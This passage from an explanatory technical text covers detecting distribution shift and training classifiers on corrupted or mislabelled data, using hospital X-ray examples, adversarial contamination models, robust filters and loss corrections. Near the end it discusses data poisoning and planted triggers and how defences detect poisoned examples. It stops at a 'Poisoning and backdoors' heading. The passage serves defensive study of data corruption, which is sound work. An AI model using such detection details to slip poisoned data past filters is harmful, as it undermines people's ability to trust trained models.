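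Cross-validation inside the pool does not reveal this. If the developers split the pool at random into ten parts, about a tenth of every part consists of mislabelled implant patients, so each model learns the false rule from nine parts and is scored as correct when it applies that rule to the tenth. The average error is 5%, and more folds or more data from the same archive would not change that. Splitting by hospital, annotator or month can help, because a fault confined to one source then shows up as a poor score on that source. A real difference between hospitals can also produce a poor score, so somebody still has to look at the records.

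### How large the trusted sample must be

An error rate measured on n random examples has a standard error of √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the true rate. With 200 trusted examples and 10% error, that is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the held-out pool is large enough that its own uncertainty is negligible, a 10-point gap between the two sets is nearly five standard errors and will be clear, while a 2-point gap is less than one standard error and can't be told apart from sampling noise.

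| Trusted examples | Standard error, in points | Gap with an 80% chance of detection, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 12 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The last column assumes a 5% significance level and a baseline error of 10%. Comparing the trusted sample with an equally small set of recent inputs is harder because both error rates are uncertain. For two sets of 200, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points. Estimates for rare classes are even less precise. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, 200 examples include only about 20 pneumonia cases, and the standard error of the share the model misses is around 7 points.

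### Tests that need no labels

Expert labels are expensive, so a team may first check whether recent inputs differ from the training inputs. One tool is a domain classifier, which *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes as follows.

1. Tag inputs from the original source 0 and recent inputs 1, ignoring the diagnoses.
2. Split each group in half, and train a classifier on the first halves to predict the tag.
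3. Score it on the second halves. If the two groups have the same distribution, it can beat 50% only by luck.

If the two groups are equal in size, random guessing would get 120 or more of 200 held-out inputs right only about three times in a thousand. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the groups. In the archive of A and B scans, d is 0.1, so even the best possible classifier would have an expected accuracy of only 55%, and the team would need nearly 800 held-out inputs for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from random guessing.

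Later versions change how the score is used to decide whether the two datasets differ. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) shuffles the tags repeatedly to estimate the accuracy expected by chance. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) reports a variant that still outperformed other tests on blurred, swirled and noisy images when the underlying classifier was weak.

Another tool compares the diagnostic model's outputs on held-out source scans with its outputs on recent scans. The team collects the probability the model assigns to each class in both sets. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of those probabilities. With C classes there are C chances of a false alarm, so the team declares a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/C.

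Rabanser and colleagues tested both tools on handwritten digits and small photographs, with simulated shifts that included noise, rotation, adversarial alterations and missing classes. The detection rates below are averaged over all the shifts.

| Recent inputs | Test on model outputs | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

Results varied widely around these averages. With 10,000 inputs, the output test detected strong noise every time and faint noise only 10% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, the test detected 84% of shifts that altered every image and 54% of those that altered a tenth of the images. In a reproduction reported in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a test on raw pixels typically needed 50 inputs to detect noise in all the images, 200 to detect it in half, and 10,000 to detect it in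 a tenth.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection when only a few inputs are odd. Checking inputs one by one works less well when the whole population has shifted. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a network on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Some tests on batches of 16 images detected the change consistently, and larger batches generally helped. Six methods that score single images ranked a shifted image above an ordinary one only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

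A test's success depends as much on what it compares as on the number of inputs. In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, a test on the model's outputs detected changes in disease prevalence well but found fewer than 5% of changes in the sex ratio of chest X-ray patients. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of scanner changes. Tests on image features from trained networks detected at least 80% of these scanner changes, but less than half of prevalence shifts. Running both tests together caught more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift with 1,000 images, with false alarms near the intended 5% on most datasets. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, an earlier study of retinal images, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) found feature tests weaker than the other two tools. The features may explain some of the difference, since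 Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results from networks trained without labels.

Roschewitz and colleagues then use the two tests to identify the type of shift. They estimate the new class proportions, resample the reference data to match them, and test again. If the feature difference disappears, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If it persists, they infer covariate shift, and if resampling removed a difference in outputs, they infer that prevalence has changed too. With 1,000 images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. But it cannot diagnose corrupted training data, so in the A-and-B archive it would report some kind of shift even if the fault were a bad import.

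A detected shift may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this did not harm the model. To check whether a shift matters, they label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new population and measure the model's accuracy on them. This takes few labels but selects extreme cases, so a random sample is safer for estimating the overall error rate. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron, a method by Ginsberg and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains new classifiers to agree with the model on the original data and disagree with it on the recent inputs. If they can disagree much more easily on the recent inputs than on fresh data from the original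 source, the original training data does little to determine the right answers for the recent inputs.

Tests on inputs alone cannot detect a change that affects only labels. If a clerk mislabels 20% of an archive and the patients stay the same, a domain classifier trained on the scans will detect no change. Pullu and colleagues ran tests on artificial data streams in which the input distribution stayed the same while the rule linking inputs to labels changed. Tests on one input column at a time missed every change in four of the five families of streams, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the data were generated. Kernel and projection tests on inputs and labels together detected the changes in all five families, but they required the labels.

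A test can also fail in the opposite way, by raising alarms almost everywhere. Pullu and colleagues injected label changes into a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol, and three of five tests raised an alarm at almost every point, whether or not anything had changed there. They attribute one test's constant alarms to columns that behave like record numbers, which differ between any two periods. A domain classifier would also rely on such columns, so it makes sense to drop identifiers and dates first.

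A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on an unchanging population, will raise about 18 false alarms a year. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a betting scheme to avoid this. For each new scan they compute the model's uncertainty and find u, the fraction of held-out source scans on which the model was no more uncertain. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1 + ε(u − 0.5) after each scan, choosing ε before they see the scan. Without a shift, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If ε = 1 and every new scan gives u = 0.9, the stake passes 20 after nine scans. Because the bet is on the average of u, the scheme can miss a shift that leaves that average at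 0.5.

### Auditing the labels

If developers suspect corruption in the training pool, the most direct check is to have experts re-read a random sample of training scans without seeing the existing labels. Each audited scan then has both a checked label and an archive label, as in the data Zhu and colleagues use, so the developers can estimate the error rate for each class directly instead of inferring it from gaps in the model's performance. If the experts overturn 20 of 200 labels, the estimated rate is 10%, again with a standard error of 2.1 points. Some disagreement is normal, though, and if two careful radiologists differ on 6% of scans, a 6% disagreement with the archive is not evidence of corruption.

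Ranking scans by how likely their labels are to be wrong is a faster way to find individual errors. The developers use cross-validation to get a prediction for every training scan from a model that was not trained on it, and send the experts the scans where the prediction most confidently contradicts the label. This finds many more wrong labels per hour than random checking, provided the model has not learned the corruption. A model that has learned it predicts the false labels on the implant patients, which puts those scans at the bottom of the list. The share of errors among the top-ranked scans also does not estimate the share in the whole archive. An audit therefore needs some randomly chosen scans even when the ranked list turns up many errors.

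It is better to sample known subgroups separately. A random audit of 200 scans from the A-and-B archive would include only about 20 B records. Choosing 50 B records at random and tracing them back to their patients would be more informative. If the experts overturn 40 of the 50 labels, the import was bad. If they overturn two and the patients turn out to be real people the hospital used to treat, the archive is probably sound and the population has changed.

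## Learning from corrupted training data with filters and robust estimates

If an audit shows that all the bad records came from one import, the developers can delete that import. Often they learn only that about a tenth of the archive is wrong and can't tell which records are affected. They then need a method that trains on the whole archive and still produces a model that does well on clean scans.

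The error bound such a method can guarantee depends on what forms the corruption can take. Theorists model the corruption as the work of an adversary with limited powers. The guarantee doesn't require a real adversary, because protection against the most harmful errors also covers clerical mistakes and faulty sensors.

### What the adversary may see and change

If an archive of 1,000 scans has a contamination rate η of 10%, the mildest model of that contamination is random classification noise, which randomly flips each label with probability η. Every label is equally likely to be flipped, so given enough data, the rule that fits the noisy labels best is also the best on clean ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy under this noise, as long as η is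 clearly below one half.

Under adversarial label noise, the adversary chooses which labels are wrong but cannot change the images. The adversary might mislabel the images of every patient with a certain implant. In the "agnostic" version, the adversary decides how to mislabel before the sample is drawn, and in a slightly harsher version, after seeing it.

In Huber's mixture, each record is a clean draw with probability 1 − η and otherwise comes from an error distribution that the adversary chose beforehand. The adversary can invent whole records, because that distribution can contain any image with any label. But the adversary cannot react to the sample or choose which clean records to remove.

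Under malicious noise, about 100 of the 1,000 records are chosen at random, and the adversary may replace each of these with anything, knowing the records that came before it. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the harshest of the five models, bounded contamination, under the name "nasty noise". In this model, the adversary reads all 1,000 records and then replaces any 100. If the archive has 80 cases of a rare disease, the adversary can remove all of them.

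This last model is known in robust statistics as strong contamination. In their lecture notes *Robust Statistics*, Bahng and Zhang (2026) also call it Huber contamination, whereas the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* reserves Huber's name for the mixture.

The last column of the table gives the lowest error that any method can guarantee in general, however much data it has. This limit applies when some available rule is perfect on clean data and the method must output a rule with one fixed answer for each input.

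| Corruption at η = 10% | What the adversary sees | What the adversary may change | Lowest guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Nothing | Nothing, as chance flips the labels | 0% |
| Adversarial labels | The clean distribution or the whole sample | 10% of the labels | 20% |
| Huber's mixture | The clean distribution | Adds records that make up 10% of the data | 11% |
| Malicious noise | Earlier records | A random 10% of the records | 11% |
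| Bounded contamination | All records | Any 10% of the records | 20% |

The formulas are 2η for the 20% entries and η/(1 − η) for the 11% entries. They show that the five models do not form a strict hierarchy. By this measure, an adversary who can alter only labels does more damage than one who can write entire records, because only the first chooses which examples to corrupt. Corrupted inputs have nevertheless been the harder problem for efficient algorithms.

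The power to choose matters more in some problems than in others. Suppose an efficient algorithm works for every input distribution and has error τ under malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues show how to convert it into an efficient algorithm with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under bounded contamination. For τ = 11.1% and η = 10%, this gives the 20% in the table. No such conversion exists in general for algorithms that have to work for only one input distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any multiple, such as a hundred, there are problems in which efficient algorithms can tolerate that many times as much malicious noise as bounded contamination.

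In the problems constructed for this proof, part of the data encodes a secret key that the learner needs. A malicious adversary can add a copy of an example with the opposite label, but the learner can then see that this bit of the key is unreliable. An adversary who chooses which examples to corrupt can overwrite the bit without leaving a trace. An algorithm that cancels out contradictory records therefore discards useful evidence.

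### What exhaustive search already achieves

ERM with 0-1 loss, which picks the rule with the fewest training errors, tolerates even bounded contamination. Let ĥ be the rule with the fewest errors on the corrupted sample and h* the rule with the fewest on the clean sample. The two samples differ in at most a fraction η of their records, so no rule's error rate can differ between them by more than η. Therefore

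clean error of ĥ ≤ corrupted error of ĥ + η ≤ corrupted error of h* + η

≤ clean error of h* + 2η

The middle step holds because ERM chose ĥ over h* on the corrupted sample. If the best rule errs on 3% of clean scans and η is 5%, ĥ errs on at most 13%, plus the usual sampling margin for new patients. The developers need not know η, remove anything or assume anything about the images.

No method that outputs a fixed rule can guarantee an error below 2η in general. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) recounts the standard proof, which needs only one common input. Suppose a model sees only a short triage form, and one combination of answers accounts for 10% of patients. Either all of these patients have pneumonia or none do. An adversary with η = 5% can relabel half of them, so that half are labelled "pneumonia" in both cases and the data look the same. A rule that always gives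 this combination the same diagnosis is therefore wrong about the full 10%, or 2η, in one of the two cases.

A rule that tosses a coin for these patients misclassifies only 5% of all patients in either case. Blanc proves that randomised rules can do better in general. Under bounded contamination, their best guaranteed error is 1.5η when the input distribution is unknown, and η when the learner knows that distribution or has enough trustworthy unlabelled inputs. Randomisation halves the limit for malicious noise.

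If no single input is common, developers can turn the randomised rule into a fixed one with about the same error. Two chest X-rays are practically never identical, so the limit of 2η is not a real barrier there. The algorithm that reaches 1.5η still relies on ERM, which it runs repeatedly on reweighted data.

Robust algorithms are therefore not needed to improve on ERM's 2η. One reason to use them is to reduce computation, since ERM with 0-1 loss generally means searching through an enormous number of rules. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that even for linear classifiers, no efficient algorithm can cope with noise without assumptions about the inputs.

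The other reason is that developers usually avoid this search by minimising a smoother loss, such as squared or logistic loss. These losses have no upper limit, so one bad record can dominate the average, and the proof above fails at its first step. The ordinary mean, which minimises squared loss, is the simplest example.

### Estimating a mean in many dimensions

Robust estimates of a mean are also useful for training models. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss, and that direction is an average over training examples. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) shows that a robust estimate of this average is enough for robust regression, though not always with the lowest possible error.

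The median works well when each record has one measurement. Suppose clean values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary controls 10% of them. The adversary does the most damage by moving values from one side of the distribution far out on the other. This shifts the median to the clean 60th percentile, which is 0.25 standard deviations from the true mean.

The achievable error depends on how heavy the tails of the clean data can be. For normally distributed data, it is of order η. If the developers know only that the variance is at most 1, it rises to order √η. Bahng and Zhang explain this with an example like the following. Suppose 99% of values are 0 and 1% are 10. If the tens are genuine, the true mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99, which is within the limit. If an adversary inserted them, the true mean is 0. Any estimate is off by at least 0.05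 in one of the two cases.

Now suppose each record has d = 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. A clean record's distance from the true mean is the square root of the sum of 10,000 squared deviations that average 1, so it is about 100. Nearly all clean records lie between 97 and 103 from the mean. A rule that deletes distant records must therefore set its threshold at 100 or more to avoid deleting most of the clean data.

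An adversary who controls η = 10% of the records can place them all at distance 100 on the same side. These records pass the distance test and shift the mean by 0.1 × 100 = 10 standard deviations. In general, the error is of order η√d (texts on robust statistics usually write ε for η). University of Washington's *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) notes that this extra factor of √d can easily make such a method statistically useless.

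The adversary can spread the displacement evenly, so that each of their records is just one standard deviation high on every measurement and no single measurement looks odd. Taking the median of each measurement separately does not help either. Each median is off by about 0.14, which adds up to a distance of 14 over 10,000 measurements. The adversary can also scatter their records, because exact copies of one record would be easy to spot, and still keep much of the shift. A displacement of 60 with a scatter of 0.8 on every measurement also gives a distance of 100 and moves the mean by 6.

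Statisticians have long known estimators that avoid the factor √d. One is the Tukey median, which is defined using the depth of a point, the smallest number of records that a plane through the point can leave on one side. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. For normal data its error is of order η whatever the dimension, but computing it for an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard. Peter Huber wrote that such estimators "break down by failing to give a timely answer". The best-case search over resilient distributions has a similar drawback, because even checking that a dataset is resilient can be intractable.

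### The spectral filter

Efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension of the data appeared only in the last decade or so. The simplest, the spectral filter, looks for an unusual direction instead of unusual records. Bahng and Zhang describe it roughly as follows.

1. Compute the mean of the records and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the highest variance.
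3. If that variance is no higher than clean data could have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, delete the records that lie farthest from the mean in that direction, and go back to step 1.

In the example, the outliers all lie 100 away in one direction. Clean data have a variance of 1 in that direction, but the mixture has a variance of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100², or about 901. Clean records lie near −10 and outliers near +90 along that direction, measured from the contaminated mean. A single threshold therefore separates the two groups, although their total distances from the true mean are the same.

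An adversary can avoid detection only by moving the outliers closer. Outliers at a distance a in some direction shift the mean by 0.1a and make the variance in that direction about 0.9 + 0.09a². If the filter stops when no direction has a variance above 2, a can be at most 3.5, and the shift is at most 0.35 instead of 10. This calculation does not depend on the number of measurements.

When the clean data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the filter guarantees an error of at most a constant times σ√η. The developers choose the cut-offs so that each round removes at least as many bad records as good ones, up to a constant factor, and the filter takes on the order of 1/η rounds. For normal data, other efficient algorithms reduce the error to order η.

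The filter needs many more records than measurements. With 10,000 of each, chance alone would produce a direction with a variance near 4, and the filter would start deleting clean records. The filter also needs a correct limit on the variance of clean records, or it may delete genuine records from an unusual scanner. Researchers have applied the same idea to internal representations of neural networks to find poisoned examples.

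Bahng and Zhang regard the spectral filter as one case of a general template. The template is to list conditions that clean data should meet, check the data against them, and use any violation to identify points to delete. For classification, the conditions must cover whatever could mislead the later fit, and a limit on variance may not be enough.

### Iterative polynomial filtering

Klivans and colleagues apply this template to classifiers that low-degree polynomials can approximate. Each label y is either +1 or −1. When some labels are wrong but the inputs are clean, an older method finds the polynomial p that minimizes the average of |y − p(x)| and predicts +1 wherever p(x) exceeds a suitable threshold. This works because some polynomial p* is close to the best classifier on clean data, and a wrong label adds at most 2 to the loss of p* at that point.

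Corrupted inputs remove this protection. If p* is a cubic, its value at x = 100 may be around a million. One such point among 10,000 would add about 100 to the average loss of p*, while all the other points together would add less than 1. The regression would then return a polynomial that fits the outlier instead of p*.

The first phase of their algorithm removes points that could do this. Nobody knows p*, but it is close to +1 or −1 on clean inputs, so p*² − 1 must be close to 0 on average. The filter therefore enforces a condition on all polynomials that are small on clean inputs, including p*² − 1.

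1. Draw a reference sample of clean inputs, without labels. Consider every polynomial, up to twice the degree of p*, whose average absolute value on this sample is very small.
2. Delete any training point at which one of these polynomials exceeds a fixed cap.
3. Find the polynomial in this family with the largest total over the remaining training points. If the total is within a set tolerance, stop.
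4. Otherwise, find a cut-off such that values beyond it are at least twice as common in the training data as in the reference sample. Delete the training points beyond it and return to step 3.

The factor of two in step 4 limits how much clean data the filter deletes. At most about half of the points that each cut deletes can be clean, so overall the filter deletes no more clean points than outliers, apart from a small allowance.

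The second phase applies the older method to the remaining points. Many of these may still be outliers, but they have little more influence than wrong labels. Suppose 10,000 points remain and the filter has limited the total of p*² − 1 to 100. An outlier at which p* equals 5 adds 24 to that total, so only about four such outliers can remain. More outliers can remain where p* is between −2 and 2, but each adds at most 3 to the loss of p*. As a result, p* still fits the data well, and the regression finds a polynomial that fits at least as well.

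The final error has three sources. Suppose the adversary replaces 100 of 1,000 clean points, and the filter catches 60 of the 100 outliers but may also delete up to 60 clean points. The resulting classifier may err on the 100 clean points the adversary removed and the 60 the filter removed, and the 40 surviving outliers can cause about 40 more errors. The total is about 200 errors in 1,000, or twice the corruption rate η, and it stays the same however many outliers the filter catches.

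The guaranteed error bound is 2η + ε, where ε is a small excess error, when some rule in the class is perfect on clean data. Otherwise, the bound also includes the error of the best rule, which makes it the same as the bound for exhaustive ERM. Before this result, researchers had efficient algorithms with optimal error only for classes that meet a stricter condition called sandwiching.

### Assumptions and running times

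The algorithm relies on three assumptions about the clean data. The first is that a low-degree polynomial approximates the best classifier on clean inputs with a mean squared error of order ε⁴.

Second, the inputs must follow a "hypercontractive" distribution, which means that a polynomial with a small average size cannot be enormous on rare clean inputs. Formally, there is a constant A such that every polynomial p of degree ℓ and every t ≥ 2 satisfy

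E|p(x)|ᵗ ≤ (At)^(ℓt) · (E|p(x)|)ᵗ

All log-concave distributions, including normal ones, meet this condition, as do lists of independent yes/no features. For linear regression, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt need the related condition that the fourth moment of the inputs in any direction is not too large compared with the square of the second moment.

Third, the developers need clean reference inputs from the target population. These need no labels, so they are easier to obtain than a trusted sample, but the theorem requires a very large number of them. With 100 measurements and a polynomial of degree 2, its formula gives more than 10¹⁶. The bound is useful for seeing how the required number grows, but not for deciding how many scans a hospital should collect.

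The running times are similarly theoretical. An intersection of k halfspaces is a rule that predicts +1 only if k linear conditions all hold. For normally distributed inputs and a fixed ε, learning one takes time d^O(log k), where O hides a constant factor. This matches the best known time for label noise alone. But the exponent grows like log(k)/ε⁸ under bounded contamination and like log(k)/ε⁴ under label noise, so halving ε multiplies it by 256 instead of 16. The exponent grows faster because the filter needs a closer polynomial approximation, which requires a higher degree.

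An earlier algorithm for the same problem had an exponent of about k⁶/ε⁴ and an error of 4η + ε. The new method is far better when k is large. For two halfspaces and ε = 0.1, the older exponent is smaller if hidden factors are ignored, but both are far too large for any computer.

Developers can also accept a higher error to get a faster algorithm. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives an algorithm for learning a single linear rule on uniformly distributed yes/no features. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but its error is guaranteed only to be within some power of η, plus ε. If that power were a square root, for example, 1% contamination could lead to 10% error.

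### When bad records may outnumber good ones

All the guarantees so far require η to be below one half. Klivans and colleagues also study heavy contamination, in which the adversary may add any number of records but cannot remove clean ones. The ratio M/m of total records to clean records is at most Q, so with Q = 2 the adversary can add as many records as there are clean ones.

The algorithm's error on clean data is at most Q times the best total error, plus ε. The best total error is the lowest error rate that any rule in the class achieves on the whole contaminated dataset. Suppose there are 1,000 clean scans and 1,000 added ones, and the best rule errs on 5% of all 2,000. Its 100 errors could all be on the clean scans, so the algorithm's clean error is guaranteed to be at most 10%, plus ε. Exhaustive ERM has the same guarantee, by the same counting argument, so the benefit of the new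 algorithm is again its speed.

In general, no method can guarantee an error below half of this, which would be 5% here. Suppose the class contains some rule and its exact opposite, and one of the two gives the correct label for every scan. The adversary adds 1,000 typical scans labelled by the incorrect rule. The data look the same whichever rule is correct, so any learner risks an error of at least 50%. The best total error is also 50% and Q is 2, so Q times the best total error is 100%. Any guarantee below half of that would be false in this case.

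For one special class, every possible rule on a finite set of inputs, Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee less than the full 10%. But the failure in their proof may have only a tiny probability, which halves with each additional possible input.

The guarantee is thus useful only if one rule fits nearly all the data, including the bad records. If the added labels contradict the clean ones, as in the example with opposite rules, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. The developers can partly check this, because the training error of any rule in the class is an upper limit on the best total error. They still need an estimate of Q from another source.

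The algorithm also needs the stricter sandwiching condition, which requires two low-degree polynomials, one never above the best classifier and one never below it, with a small average gap between them on clean inputs. An ordinary approximation can be far off where clean inputs are rare, which is where an adversary would put outliers. The two polynomials bound the classifier at every input, so once the filter has made the gap small on the remaining data, the lower polynomial must fit the classifier there too. The filter also deletes points more cautiously to protect the clean minority. With Q = 2 and ε = 0.1, it deletes points only where they are at least 40 times as common as expected from clean data.

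The next table compares running times for an excess error of 0.1.

| Rules and clean inputs | Label noise only | Bounded contamination | Heavy contamination, Q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces, normal inputs | d^O(log k) | d^O(log k) | d^O(k⁶) |
| Monotone rules, uniform yes/no features | about 2^√d | about 2^√d | at least 2^(cd), for some constant c > 0 |

A monotone rule is one where switching a feature from "no" to "yes" can never change the prediction from +1 to −1. The last entry for these rules is a proven lower limit. It holds because a monotone rule constrains a pair of records only if one has a "yes" wherever the other does, which is rare for random records. With 100 features, the chance for a given pair is less than one in a trillion. Suppose all 1,000 clean records have the label +1, and the adversary adds 1,000 random records labelled −1. Almost certainly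 no pair conflicts, so some monotone rule fits all 2,000 records perfectly and the best total error is zero. The guarantee would then require a clean error of at most ε, but the data would look the same if every clean label were −1, so the learner cannot tell which label is the clean one.

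## Mislabelled and poisoned data in neural networks and language models

The bounds and filters for corrupted training data suit models that are too simple to fit every training example. A linear rule trained on 10,000 scans, 1,000 of them mislabelled, can't match every label, so many of the wrong labels show up as errors. A large neural network can match every label, including the wrong ones, so they may not show up as errors. Such networks can reach zero training error even when photographs are labelled at random.

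The counting argument behind the 2η limit still holds for the training scans. If 10% of an archive's labels are wrong and a network reproduces every label, it misdiagnoses exactly those 10%. But extending the argument to new patients requires a margin for sampling error, which is too wide to be useful for a large network. The efficient filters are also hard to apply to images. There is no known reason to expect a low-degree polynomial in the pixel values to recognise pneumonia. The spectral filter needs more records than there are measurements in each record, and a scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million measurements.

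Wrong labels often harm networks less than this suggests, because a network mostly learns patterns shared by many examples in its first passes through the data and fits isolated wrong labels later. Several practical methods depend on this order, and they tend to fail when the wrong labels themselves share a pattern.

### Correcting the loss with a confusion matrix

Suppose a hospital archive records 40% of its pneumonia patients as healthy and 10% of its healthy patients as having pneumonia. These rates form a confusion matrix.

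| True condition | Archive says pneumonia | Archive says healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Healthy | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In forward correction, the developers apply this matrix to the network's output during training.

1. The network gives a probability p that the patient has pneumonia.
2. The matrix converts p into the probability that the archive's label is "pneumonia", which is 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.5p + 0.1.
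3. The loss compares this second probability with the archive's label, and the training algorithm adjusts the network.
4. After training, the developers drop the matrix and use p directly.

Suppose 80% of the patients in a group with similar scans have pneumonia. Only half of the scans are labelled "pneumonia" in the archive, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5. Ordinary training would push the network's output towards 0.5, while corrected training would push it towards 0.8, the value of p for which the converted probability is 0.5.

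Backward correction changes the loss instead. If the archive's label is "pneumonia", the developers use 1.8 times the loss for "pneumonia" minus 0.8 times the loss for "healthy". If the label is "healthy", they use 1.2 times the loss for "healthy" minus 0.2 times the loss for "pneumonia". Patients who have pneumonia are labelled "pneumonia" 60% of the time and "healthy" 40% of the time, so for them the two corrected losses average to exactly the loss for the correct label. The same is true for healthy patients.

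Both versions are right on average over many similar scans, but the averaging doesn't help when a network can fit each scan separately. If the archive labels a scan "pneumonia", the forward-corrected loss is lowest at p = 1, and if it labels the scan "healthy", the loss is lowest at p = 0. Given enough training, the network therefore still memorises the archive's mistakes. Backward correction can be worse because it subtracts a logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit. The total can then fall towards minus infinity as the network becomes more confident about a single scan. Developers usually need to stop training early or constrain the network in some other way.

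The correction also assumes that the error rates depend only on the true class. Zhu and colleagues give the example of annotators who mistake wolves for huskies at about the same rate whatever the background. But they point out that a blurry X-ray is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one, so the rates vary from scan to scan. Their theory allows for this, but it requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every kind of input. The healthy implant patients whom a faulty program always labels "pneumonia" violate that requirement. Among implant patients, the false-positive rate is 1 and the label gives no information about who has pneumonia, so no matrix can recover the true diagnosis.

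Even when the assumption holds, the developers still have to estimate the matrix. With only about 20 pneumonia cases in a trusted sample of 200, an estimated miss rate of 40% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the true rate is 40% but the developers estimate 29%, the corrected model will rule out pneumonia in patients whose real chance of having it is between 50% and 61%.

### Keeping the examples that fit

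Other methods try to drop the wrong labels, which requires no matrix. The simplest one keeps the low-loss examples.

1. Train the network on everything for a few passes.
2. In each new batch, compute the loss on every example.
3. Update the network using only the 90% with the lowest loss, if about 10% of the labels are wrong.

Iterative trimmed loss makes a similar selection over the whole dataset. The developers train a model, keep the 90% of examples with the lowest loss, and train again on those. They repeat this until the selection stops changing. An example dropped in one round can return in the next. This is a best-case, min-min search, so it can also settle on a poor solution. Suppose 60 brightness errors are 0 and 40 are 10, and the method keeps the 60 that fit best. Starting from an estimate of 4, the mean, it keeps all the zeros and arrives at 0. Starting from 7, it keeps the 40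 tens and 20 of the zeros, moves to 6.7, and stays there.

Both methods need a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the developers drop 200 examples, they lose at least 100 good ones, which may well include rare but valid cases. The developers must also rank the examples before the network has memorised them. Once every loss is near zero, ranking by loss does little to identify the wrong labels.

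The more serious failure occurs when the corrupt examples are easy to learn. The implant patients are a case of this, because one visible feature predicts all their false labels. The same is often true of deliberately planted examples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that networks generally learn poisoned examples more easily than benign ones, and that most low-loss examples are poisoned. A method that keeps low-loss examples would then keep poisoned examples and discard clean data.

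The paper's defence reverses the usual selection. It first trains a model to learn the poison as thoroughly as possible, by concentrating on the low-loss half of the data and raising the loss on the other half. The developers treat the examples that this model fits well as suspect, remove them, and train a new model on the rest. No fixed cut-off separates poisoned from benign examples exactly, since some benign examples also have low loss. The reversed rule would also work badly on an archive with only scattered clerical errors, because it would remove the easiest correct examples. Developers therefore need some idea of the kind of corruption before they can decide whether to remove the examples with low loss or those with high loss.

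Examples can also be ranked by the size of their gradient instead of their loss. Liu (2022), in *Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks Under Data Corruption*, filters by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example would change the model's parameters. Liu also treats planted triggers as a label-noise problem. The method trains on inputs altered to raise the loss as much as possible, which reduces the influence of small patterns such as triggers, and handles the false labels with a noisy-label algorithm. It presumably works only when the trigger is a small change to the input.

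### Using a trusted sample

A trusted sample can help developers decide when to stop training or how much data to trim. Zhu and colleagues use one to relabel part of the training data, and their procedure works with many kinds of classifier.

1. Train a model on the large archive to estimate, for each scan, the probability that the archive's label is "pneumonia".
2. Estimate the archive's error rates from the trusted sample.
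3. Compute the archive probability at which the true chance of pneumonia is one half. With error rates of 40% and 10%, this is 0.35.
4. Assign new labels to the scans that lie well above or below that threshold.
5. For the scans near it, either ask experts to label the most informative ones, or draw provisional labels at random in a way that preserves the uncertainty.
6. Train the final classifier on the result.

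With a safety margin of 0.1, for example, scans above 0.45 would get the label "pneumonia" and scans below 0.25 the label "healthy". Without the margin, a small error in the estimated rates would mislabel many borderline scans. Zhu and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier methods in diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays.

The procedure assumes that mistakes occur at the same rates in the archive as in the trusted sample. If the experts audited scans from only one of two hospitals, and clerks at the other made different errors, the new labels for the second hospital's scans could be wrong. A small random sample can also miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one scan in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no example of it.

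### Poisoning and backdoors

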